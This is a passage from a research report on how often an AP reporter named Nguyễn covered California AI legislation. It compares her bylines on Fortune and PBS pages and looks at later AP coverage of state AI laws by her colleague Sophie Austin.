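SB 243 also lets people sue for damages if a violation harms them, according to DLA Piper, which makes it somewhat stronger than the reminders and protocols suggest. DLA Piper also notes that Newsom promised to work with legislators in 2026 to build on it. Both details would have helped readers judge the outcome.

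### How many of her stories were about AI

Of the 15 stories on Fortune's page from October 2024 to May 2026, only the one on the chatbot law is about AI, compared with seven of the previous 15. None of the ten stories on PBS's page from July to November 2025 is about AI.

Both pages omit some of her work. She wrote at least two AI stories within two weeks, the SB 53 report and the chatbot story. Fortune's page lists the chatbot story but not the SB 53 report. The PBS page lists neither, though both fall within the dates it covers.

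The periods are also hard to compare. The 15 stories from 2024 appeared in under five months, at the height of the legislative session, while the later 15 are spread over more than nineteen months. In a more comparable period, from mid-May to mid-October 2025, Fortune published six of her stories, one of them about AI. That is still a smaller share than in 2024, but with so few stories, one editor's choice can change the share considerably. She may have spent time on the special election that would otherwise have gone to AI bills, or PBS may have wanted redistricting stories more. The pages show that these two outlets published fewer of her AI stories, but they aren't evidence that the AP gave the subject to someone else.

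### Her position since May 2026

Nguyễn's latest known story is the one on Newsom's budget of 15 May 2026, which Fortune credits to her and the AP. It was still the newest on her Fortune page in mid-November. Web searches up to early December, which were not exhaustive, found no later byline, no AP staff page for her, and no announcement that she had left the agency or changed her beat.

The longest gap between her stories on that Fortune page is six months, but a gap there doesn't mean she had stopped working. Fortune published nothing by her between 13 October 2025 and 7 January 2026, while PBS listed four of her stories from those months.

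Her colleague Sophie Austin wrote the AP's report on the next large group of AI laws, which ABC News published on 30 September 2026 as *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*. Austin reported that the laws addressed job losses and workplace surveillance. Earlier that month Newsom had signed a law requiring companies to assess the risks of AI chatbots before releasing them, possibly the follow-up he had promised after vetoing AB 1064. Austin's report doesn't mention Nguyễn. The two had both covered the legislature since 2023 and sometimes shared a byline, so one story by Austin is little evidence that either reporter's assignment had changed.

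Around the start of December 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator announced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, whose headline included the phrase "speed limits". The senator appears to be Josh Becker, who promotes "AI pacing legislation" on his website. A search found no AP coverage of the bill by Nguyễn or anyone else. The latest evidence of her working at the AP is therefore from May 2026, and her position after that is unknown.
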